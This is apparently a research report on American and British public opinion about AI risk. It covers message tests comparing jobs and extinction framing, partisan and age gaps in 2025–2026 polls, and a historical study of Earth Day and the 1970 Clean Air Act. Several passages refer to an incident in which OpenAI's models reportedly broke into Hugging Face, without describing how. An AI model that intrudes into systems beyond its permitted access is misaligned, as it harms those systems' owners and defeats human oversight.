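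Some of the 27% may not mean it. In 2023, 72% of adults told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports that the figure had fallen to 56% by early 2025, among about 5,600 adults. But this calm doesn't prove that people who say they expect extinction are insincere, because people also stay relaxed about other things they sincerely expect, including their own deaths.

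The Argument's poll cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the right campaign depends on which is true. A campaign would need to offer people who feel helpless a remedy they can demand, but offer evidence to people who never quite believed the warning. Experiments with different messages give some clues.

### What happens when researchers test the warnings

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation and other campaign and policy organisations, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages dealt with each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Every participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random,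 and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. The method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

Of the six topics tested, jobs ranked first and children did nearly as well. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Catastrophic misuse is as much a part of advanced AI risk as loss of control, so the test doesn't show that the whole subject puts people off.

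This method prevents people from rating everything highly. But each "most" comes with a "least", so the scores sum to roughly zero. Some theme has to come first and another last, whether all 18 messages would have led people to contact their representatives or none would. The researchers' focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

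Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tried to measure whether warnings about AI lead people to act. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described an experiment with eight conditions that would measure both people's intentions and their tangible actions, such as signing a petition. The lab's preregistered trial of March 2026 (the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance) randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. On the resulting index of willingness to act, environmental harms reportedly scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

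The scores appear to be set relative to the most mobilising harm, which marks the top of the scale, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. It also doesn't measure how far behind extinction was in absolute terms. Suppose readers rated their willingness to act from 1 to 7, environmental harms averaged 5.0, and a score of zero corresponded to 4.5. Extinction's score of 14 would then correspond to an average of 4.57, less than half a point below environmental harms.

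More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is an action, but it takes little effort for someone already at a screen. The figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than people who read about water and electricity. If the lab kept to eight conditions, each had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups would need to differ by about six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

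Still, messages about extinction came last in two countries and under two quite different methods, which is better evidence than either test alone. The results are less consistent on which message works best. Messages about jobs did best in the United States but scored well below those about environmental harms in Britain, and the American test did not include an environmental message.

Both tests took place before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The research firm Engagious was testing messages during the summer when the story came out, using dial tests, in which focus group participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

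In the first round, the script argued that people should take catastrophe seriously because the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. After hearing it, they found the warnings about future catastrophe plausible, though these had sounded like conjecture in July.

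This suggests that disbelief was a large part of the problem, and that evidence can overcome it. It also helps explain why the break-in hardly moved the national polls, since many people had missed the news. But other things also changed between the rounds. The new script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanising.

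Focus groups are good for finding out how people reason, which words they find confusing and what objections they raise. Some conservative men, for example, worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A researcher using a questionnaire might never have asked about this. But focus groups can't show what share of the country would react the same way, and Engagious doesn't report participant numbers. They also can't show whether participants' horror lasted beyond the session, and participants didn't have to act on it.

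### Whether extinction distracts from other harms

Critics of extinction warnings also say talk of doom draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits the AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk distracts people in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

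One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks and a third about benefits. Each read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news stories in the style of *The New York Times*. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or what impact they would have if they happened. The third experiment included all three ratings. The table gives the average difference between the group that read about existential risks and the control group.

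| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
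| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would appear significant by chance alone.

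The headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, by about 7% of the length of the five-point scale, with little sign that they made immediate harms seem smaller. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment fits the critics' theory, and it narrowly missed the significance threshold after adjustment. The larger third experiment did not repeat it. Based on that experiment's unadjusted p-value, the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a small distraction remains possible but a large one is unlikely.

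In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Oddly, they rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as the impact of immediate harms. This may be because ratings bunched near the top of the scale, but it could well be because participants had never really pictured the catastrophe.

Survey evidence is consistent with the experiments. Jamie E and Moss found that Americans who agreed that AI poses significant danger also tended to agree with statements about bias and privacy, including one that put such issues ahead of more speculative harms. A habit of agreeing with every statement is unlikely to explain this, because those who saw danger tended to reject a statement in favour of accelerating AI. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats Hoes and Gilardi's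 result as an example of a general rule that one worry seldom displaces another.

That may be true of individuals but not of institutions. A survey respondent can rate two harms nine out of ten each, but a legislature can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they don't settle how it affects political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

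### Lead with jobs, or with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should lead with harms to jobs and children. They cite three psychological barriers to talking about extinction: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They argue that harms to jobs and children avoid these barriers, and that once these harms make AI an important political issue, the public will demand rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

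Their experiment supports the ranking of themes but not the explanation for it, because extinction would also have come last if participants had thought it unlikely. The Engagious sessions are weak evidence against the first barrier. If people mainly recoil from reminders of death, a more believable threat should have made participants less willing to listen, but they became more willing.

A more serious objection is that a campaign about jobs may win policies on jobs rather than on AI safety. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warns that advocates who try to turn public worry into an organised constituency are "summoning spirits" they cannot control. That constituency might demand a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, which voters in The Argument's poll said they would support if AI did cause the widespread problems people fear. These might be good policies, but they wouldn't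 stop a company from building a system it couldn't control.

In the first round of Engagious's research, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included federal testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a kill switch for use in a crisis, all of which bear directly on loss of control. This suggests that people may support rules to prevent extinction without fearing it. But the participants were responding to policies a researcher had shown them. People who joined a campaign because they worry about their jobs might never think of a kill switch if they chose their own demands, and might settle for a retraining scheme.

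In Britain, a campaign about a nearby harm has already led to broader rules. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than teenagers and self-harm, and ministers have kept extending it. But the law still concerns online platforms, and a campaign about chatbots and children would have to broaden further than that to produce rules on training superintelligence.

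Other advocates think people who fear extinction should say so. They argue partly that a campaigner who privately expects AI to kill everyone, but talks in public only about homework and electricity bills, will look deceitful when the audience finds out. They can also point to evidence that plain warnings persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Those who knew least about the subject moved most. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of people said they were more concerned after spending an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks.

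Neither result carries over easily to the public. People who attend a book talk about existential risk are unusual, and this audience began with a median of 50%, while ordinary Americans put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 15%. Wilson's participants reported their own change of mind after being given a warning, and they could have guessed which answer the researcher wanted. Most importantly, both studies measured belief, and The Argument's poll suggests that belief in extinction is not what makes people prioritize AI.

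Politicians may respond better than the public does. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) credits about three full-time advisers with persuading 125 British parliamentarians from several parties, in sixteen months, to sign a statement that recognises the extinction risk and calls for binding regulation. The advisers also helped to bring about two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons. They got people with some power to act by naming the danger outright. But signing commits a backbencher to little, and the campaign has yet to produce a binding law. Because the method relies on private briefings, its results are also little evidence of what would bring the public out to protest.

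Campaigners can combine warnings about current problems with warnings about catastrophe. Engagious recommends starting with current problems, moving on to the Hugging Face break-in and only then raising catastrophe, though it did not test that order against any other. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how climate campaigners similarly tied traffic pollution to long-term warming.

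There is little evidence of what people do without a researcher present, and what exists is hard to compare. PauseAI, a group that campaigns mainly about extinction, held its largest protest yet in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project collapsed. The comparison exaggerates how much more the nearby harm motivates people, since signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The Pennsylvanians also had a realistic chance of stopping a single decision close to home, which the marchers did not. If helplessness stops worried people from acting, a winnable demand may matter as much as the choice of harm, but none of the experiments varied the demand while holding the harm constant.

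## How concern differs by party, sex, age and other groups

In mid-2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI. By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried on several measures, though not all. If this gap persists, people from the two parties will find it harder to campaign together.

### How the parties drew level and moved apart

When Pew began tracking concern and excitement about AI in 2021, Republicans were the more concerned party. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The share of Republicans fell from about 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party among its supporters.) The parties were level in 2025 because concern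 had risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans, and nothing in the series suggested that they would stay level.

Polls suggest that by 2026 the left was more concerned about AI than the right. In September 2026, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious that month. According to YouGov, in 2023 conservatives were 3 points more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI ending the human race, but by 2026 they were 17 points less likely.

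Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of the companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of well-known American companies. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X.

Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government to regulate AI, a reversal from 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew surveys from 2024 and February 2026. The share with little or no confidence in the government to effectively regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

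These questions all differ from the one Pew has asked since 2021, so they don't prove that the two parties kept diverging in that series. Pew asked its question again in June 2026, but *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks down the answers by age, not by party.

### Which questions divide the parties

Democrats and Republicans still give similar answers to some questions. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison online survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*). The parties also differ little on human control of AI and the protection of workers. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that each should be a high priority for the government (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans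 think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
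| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| AI's overall impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
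| Government should prioritise human control and workers | AP-NORC, September 2026 | Similar | Similar | Little or none |

Chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points in Annenberg's survey, so the difference in views of AI's overall impact may not be real. The gaps of 20 points or more are far too large to be due to chance.

The parties agree most on broad aims and disagree most on whether someone should act now. Republicans can call human control of AI important without taking sides, because nobody campaigns against it. But saying that AI is developing too fast implies that someone should slow it down. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections, but added that "the speed doesn't really bother me". Opp would count as worried in a poll about AI's harms but not in one about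 its pace.

The parties also differ over aims that conflict with other things people want. In AP-NORC's poll, Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters in Politico's September poll were especially keen to keep America's lead over other countries. Even so, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* found that when voters had to choose in April 2026, more Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them, even if America might lose its lead over China as a result.

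Questions about risk fit this pattern less well. The Wisconsin researchers and YouGov both asked how great the risks were, but the gap between the parties was 2 points in one survey and 24 in the other. The surveys took place eleven months apart, before and after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and used different scales. The parties' views may have diverged, or Republicans may be willing to call AI "very risky" but not its risks "very serious". Repeating the Wisconsin survey would help settle this.

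### Trump, technology companies and the environment

Party cues are one possible cause. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, but his statements about the danger changed over the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

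YouGov and AP-NORC interviewed people in the two weeks after Trump's "hoax" remark, which may have influenced Republicans' answers. The remark cannot have created the gap over regulation, because 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had already told Annenberg in February and March that the government was doing too little. Trump may have contributed to that gap earlier, but his influence has limits, since more than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast and that the government has done too little about it.

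If Trump shapes how dangerous Republicans think AI is, his softer tone in November should have made them more willing to admit concern. AP-NORC could test this by repeating its question about pace in the same words, though other news since September would make any change harder to attribute to him.

YouGov found that concern about AI causing human extinction rose among liberals but hardly moved among conservatives. This doesn't fit well with a simple account of political cues, because concern among conservatives should have fallen if Trump had persuaded his supporters that AI was safe. Perhaps his reassurance stopped conservatives from growing more worried as liberals did. Liberals may also have turned against AI because Trump promotes it, or have taken the news about AI more seriously.

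The Axios Harris results suggest that feelings about companies and their owners matter as well. Anthropic's gap is only 1 point, smaller than OpenAI's, although both companies sell chatbots and are trying to build more powerful AI. If Democrats had turned against the technology alone, the two gaps should be similar. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that the public had seen big technology companies as left-leaning for a decade, and that all the AI firms except Anthropic had since shifted to the right.

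Most people are less familiar with Anthropic, which may also explain some of the difference. In February 2026, 44% of adults told Pew they used ChatGPT, and 6% said they used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Many people who rated Anthropic may have known little about it, and vague views are unlikely to differ much by party.

Many Republicans, as well as Democrats, distrust AI companies. In September, 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. But the gap between the parties has grown. In Pew's 2024 survey, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats.

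Concern for the environment explains less of the partisan gap. The environment did produce the widest gap of the 13 areas in Annenberg's two surveys, with 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expecting AI to harm it. But the gap was also 16 points for jobs, 15 for the economy and 14 for household utility bills, so Democrats were more pessimistic even about things with no obvious link to the environment. Environmental concern also would not explain why liberals have become more afraid of extinction from AI.

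AI also seems to divide the parties less than other environmental subjects do. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), describes a 2025 poll in which Democrats were 13 points more concerned than Republicans about AI's environmental impact, the smallest gap for any industry in the poll. Opposition to local data centres grew in both parties between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

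People's answers may also reflect their opinion of whoever is in power. Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats about government regulation of AI when Joe Biden was president, and Democrats became the more sceptical party under Trump. A Democrat who says the government has done too little may be judging Trump as much as AI. If so, part of the gap between the parties could close or reverse under a Democratic president, however the technology develops.

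These polls can show that the environment is at most a partial explanation, but they can't separate the effects of Trump's cues, dislike of technology owners and dislike of the party in power, because all three changed at about the same time. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of the cues. Researchers would randomly assign some Republicans to see the "hoax" remark and others to see the remark about guardrails, then ask both groups how serious the danger was.

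### Age, sex, education and use of AI

Opinion divides differently by age and experience with AI than by party. The table gives results from Annenberg's summer survey. Frequent users are people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

| Group | AI's overall impact will be negative | AI will harm the environment | Government has done too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 41% | 58% | 80% |
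| Republicans | 36% | 37% | 58% |
| Aged 18–29 | 47% | 67% | 74% |
| Aged 30–49 | 42% | 53% | 64% |
| Aged 50–64 | 40% | 41% | 67% |
| Aged 65 and over | 30% | 35% | 70% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 54% | 54% | 71% |
| Occasional users | 40% | 47% | 70% |
| Frequent users | 29% | 46% | 63% |

People's expectations of AI are most strongly linked to how much they use it, while support for more regulation is most strongly linked to party. Non-users are nearly twice as likely as frequent users to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country, but most people in every group want the government to do more. A coalition for regulation could therefore include frequent users, although they might leave if its leaders attacked the technology itself.

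Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Young adults' views give reason to doubt that familiarity alone is reassuring. In Annenberg's survey, 37% of adults under 30 were frequent users, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over, yet the younger group was much more pessimistic. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* also found in August 2026 that some people who use AI worried about it. The share of Americans angry about AI had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

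Concern about AI has risen quickly among young adults. In 2024, 39% of adults under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, 20 points below people aged 65 and over. By June 2026, the share had risen to 55%, compared with 59% of the oldest group. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% to 73%. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of adults aged 18 to 29 told Bentley-Gallup that AI did more harm than good.

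Young people are the most negative group in some polls but not in others, which seems to depend on the question. When Pew asks about concern and excitement, the oldest Americans are slightly more worried. But when Pew asked in February 2026 about AI's impact on society over 20 years, 48% of adults under 30 expected it to be negative, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. This may be because older people feel uneasy about AI in their daily lives, while younger people expect to live longer with its effects on the country.

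Axios suggests that the growing party gap partly reflects young people's fears for entry-level jobs, because younger voters lean left. That could explain some of the gap over the environment, since concern about the environment varies even more by age than by party. But age differences are too small to explain the gap over regulation. Even if every Democrat were under 30 and every Republican were between 30 and 49, age alone would put the parties only 10 points apart on whether the government has done too little, according to Annenberg's figures. The actual gap is 22 points. Use of AI doesn't explain the gap either, since about a third of each party use it frequently and about a fifth did not use it in the past month.

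In the Wisconsin survey, 51% of women and 45% of men thought AI very or extremely risky for society. The sexes differed more on federal funding for AI research, which more than half of men but only about four in ten women supported. Democrats supported it more than Republicans did, by 54% to 45%, which is hard to explain if Democrats simply dislike AI more. Democrats may have been thinking of university scientists rather than the owners of AI companies.

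Education made no difference to how risky people thought AI was for society. The figure was 48% both for people with a degree and for those who had not gone beyond high school. But 61% of graduates supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 39% of the less educated group. Support also rose with income, from 46% in households earning under $35,000 to 68% in those earning at least $200,000. Better-off Americans see about as much danger as others, but may be more supportive of the research because they expect more of the benefits.

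Neither Annenberg nor the Wisconsin team reports results by race or religion, which matter to anyone who hopes to build a coalition through churches and civil rights groups. Sample size is one obstacle, since a religious group that makes up 6% of adults would account for about 80 of Annenberg's 1,320 interviews, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The survey might miss a 15-point difference between two such groups. Endorsements by religious leaders are therefore weak evidence of what their members think.

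### People who trust neither party

AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party on AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Most of the rest trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and about three in ten on each side chose neither.

This distrust could help a coalition. Party leaders will find it harder to tell voters which side to take on AI if those voters don't trust the party on it. The voters may listen to union officials, clergy or scientists instead. Distrustful voters are also spread across both parties, so a campaign could recruit them without seeming to belong to either. Stephanie Stewart, a 53-year-old teacher in Utah who calls herself moderate, told the Associated Press that Trump was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted. She doubted that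 the Democrats would do better, and said "we need to try to do something".

Voters' low expectations of both parties could also hinder a coalition, because only elected politicians can pass binding laws, and candidates have little reason to make promises about AI to people who expect nothing useful from them. Some of these voters may feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects driverless trucks to take his job, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

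Handing AI regulation to an international body would not avoid partisan distrust. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and a third trusted the European Union. Among Democrats, 36% trusted the United States and 54% trusted the EU. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China, and a treaty on superintelligence would be clearly incomplete without it.

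Either party could still make AI its own issue. Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* on 15 September that Republicans had a small lead on handling AI in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant lead for Democrats. AP-NORC's 2-point difference is well within its margin of error. Pollsters use different samples and wording, but results this inconsistent suggest that many voters have only a weak preference. If one party does make AI its own issue, the coalition will have to persuade the other party's supporters to back their opponents' cause.

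## Earth Day and the American pollution laws of the 1970s

In 1970 Republicans and Democrats both tried to become the party of clean air. That year Congress passed the Clean Air Act with a single vote against it, and President Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which banned most uses of the pesticide DDT two years later. These measures followed Earth Day, the largest demonstration the country had seen, whose participants had not agreed on a list of demands. The Earth Day coalition has as clear a claim to have won laws as any broad coalition against harms from technology, though historians dispute how much credit it deserves.

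### From separate worries to one movement

In 1962, the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a bestseller about the damage pesticides do to wildlife. Farmers had sprayed DDT widely since the late 1940s, and EBSCO's *U.S. Government Bans DDT* describes how it thinned eggshells and reduced bird populations. Carson's book alarmed many readers, but the environment was still barely an issue in the 1968 presidential election.

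In January 1969 an oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, fouled local beaches, and in June an oil slick on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire. Russell Train, who advised Nixon on the environment, wrote in a memo the next spring that the Santa Barbara spill had "crystallized the amorphous concern".

Before Earth Day, people complained about smog, sewage, pesticides and litter separately, much as people today worry separately about AI's effects on jobs, children and human survival. The historian Adam Rome says in *Earth Day Turns 50* that nobody used the phrase "environmental movement" until journalists began covering the preparations for Earth Day.

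### A national event without a platform

Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, toured the damage in California. On the flight home he read about teach-ins, where students and lecturers debated the Vietnam War. In September 1969 he proposed a national teach-in on the environment, first in Seattle and six days later to the United Auto Workers, according to *Tracing Earth Day's Origins*, from the website Gaylord Nelson, Founder of Earth Day. Newspapers reprinted the idea, and his office received many letters.

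Nelson recruited Representative Paul McCloskey, a California Republican, as co-chair to show that the event belonged to neither party. According to *A Grassroots Movement*, the first donations came from the UAW and the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions. The UAW's members made cars, and car exhaust was one of the campaign's targets. The UAW says its president, Walter Reuther, told members that the environment was their home too, not just scenery for people on holiday.

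Fred Dutton, an experienced Democratic operative, advised Nelson to run the teach-in like an election campaign, with a detailed platform, vetted volunteers and an official song. Nelson refused and told people to mark the day "in any way they want". Denis Hayes, a 25-year-old former student president, ran a small Washington office that answered letters and passed ideas between towns on a budget of $124,000. When money ran short in February 1970, Nelson considered closing the office, because by then the local groups could manage without it.

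Those groups chose their own issues. *April 22, 1970*, also from the Nelson website, describes Mexican American students in Albuquerque who marched on a sewage plant whose smell spread through a Latino neighbourhood, and a mother in Philadelphia who arranged bus tours of the refineries near her home. In Albion, Michigan, volunteers cleaned up a stretch of river that the city wanted to turn into a park.

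In an essay for the history blog Process History, Rome argues that Earth Day grew so large because Nelson refused to take control of it. Tens of thousands of local organisers, many of them new to the cause, had to decide for themselves what counted as an environmental problem and whom to invite. Many were still working on the environment when Rome interviewed them decades later.

The lack of a platform also let a business owner and a socialist attend the same event without agreeing on what caused pollution. But it meant politicians could decide for themselves what the crowds wanted from Congress. Good Morning America's *The real history of Earth Day and story behind the global eco-celebration* reports that Hayes, one of the organisers, afterwards turned to that November's congressional elections and targeted a "dirty dozen" of sitting members.

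### How many people took part

The usual estimate of participation in Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, is 20 million people, about one American in ten. According to the magazine Irish America, the figure comes from a tally by news agencies. It is a rough estimate, because nobody could have counted everyone at some 12,000 events. Rome counts about 1,500 participating colleges, while a press report at the time gave 2,000. Both give 10,000 schools.

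Schoolchildren probably made up much of the 20 million. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, estimated that 10 million pupils took part, and many of them may have done little more than attend school that Wednesday. Only 48 of about 1,300 young adults surveyed in 1973 recalled joining a demonstration, protest, march or sit-in at any time in 1970. People who had picked up litter or sat through a teach-in may not have counted it as a demonstration, but the 20 million were still not all marchers.

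Earth Day still impressed politicians. Rome told Curwood in *The History of Earth Day* (2026) that Congress closed for the day because two-thirds of its members, from both parties, were due to give speeches.

### Why the parties outbid each other

*The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels, Follett and Davis, 2020) uses White House memos to show how closely Nixon's staff followed public opinion. A private poll for the White House in May 1971 found that only the Vietnam War and the economy worried Americans more than the environment did. In that poll, 79% called air and water pollution a very important problem, and 74% wanted the government to spend more on it. A large majority was also concerned about AI in 2026, but AI was not among the issues that worried them most.

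In the same poll, 77% said they would close a factory that continually broke pollution laws, but only 45% would shut down polluters if many of their neighbours lost their jobs as a result.

Nixon did not share the public's concern. William Ruckelshaus, whom he chose as the first head of the EPA, recalled that Nixon thought the environmental movement reflected "weaknesses of the American character", according to Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016). But Nixon wanted to be re-elected in 1972, and his likely opponent was Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine known as "Mr. Clean". Party leaders had put Muskie on an unglamorous committee as a punishment, and he became chairman of its new pollution subcommittee in 1963. By December 1970 a Harris poll had Muskie ahead of Nixon.

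Nixon told his adviser John Whitaker not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, since nobody could, but Nixon still wanted to mount a credible challenge. In February 1970 he proposed national air quality standards. Muskie had always preferred regional standards, and two years earlier had warned Congress against a federal "straitjacket". He now accepted national standards and made them much stricter. His bill required regulators to base them on public health alone, whatever the cost to industry. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than those of 1970, whether or not carmakers yet knew how. Citizens could sue if the government failed to enforce the law.

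Daniels and colleagues cite an earlier argument that the two men faced a "politicians' dilemma". Each gained by promising more than the other, and whoever stopped first would lose the issue, so they ended up with a stricter law than either wanted. This kind of competition requires voters who care about an issue and a party that thinks it can still win them over. If Nixon had given up on voters who worried about pollution, he would have had no reason to compete.

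Despite the rivalry between the leaders, senators and staff from both parties worked together on the bill. Muskie's subcommittee met in private, and its other members, including the Republican Howard Baker, contributed much of what made the bill strict. According to National Geographic, the Republicans' lawyer and Muskie's chief aide often rode home together in a pickup truck, dictating the text into a recorder.

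The House passed its weaker version 374 to 1, according to the Natural Resources Council of Maine. The Senate passed Muskie's version 73 to 0, as the Congressional Record (1970) shows. Even Robert Griffin of Michigan, a staunch ally of the car industry, voted for it after a token protest. Time (1970) reported that one senator told Muskie, "You've just gotten motherhood through!"

### Did the movement cause the laws?

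Congress had already passed air pollution laws in 1955, 1963, 1965 and 1967, each a little stronger than the last. The House approved the 1965 law on car exhaust by 294 to 4, according to the University of Delaware Library, so lopsided votes for clean air were not new in 1970. The legal scholar Christopher Ahlers therefore sees the 1970 Act as the result of gradual evolution rather than of that year's events. The order of events also makes it harder to claim that the demonstrations produced the law.

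| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1969 | Nelson proposes a national teach-in |
| December 1969 | A Senate clean air bill still takes account of what is technically feasible |
| 1 January 1970 | Nixon signs the National Environmental Policy Act |
| 10 February | Nixon proposes national air quality standards |
| March | Senators introduce a bill to rewrite the existing law |
| 22 April | Earth Day |
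| June | The House passes its bill |
| 9 July | Nixon announces the plan for the EPA |
| 22 September | The Senate passes Muskie's bill |
| 31 December | Nixon signs the Clean Air Act |

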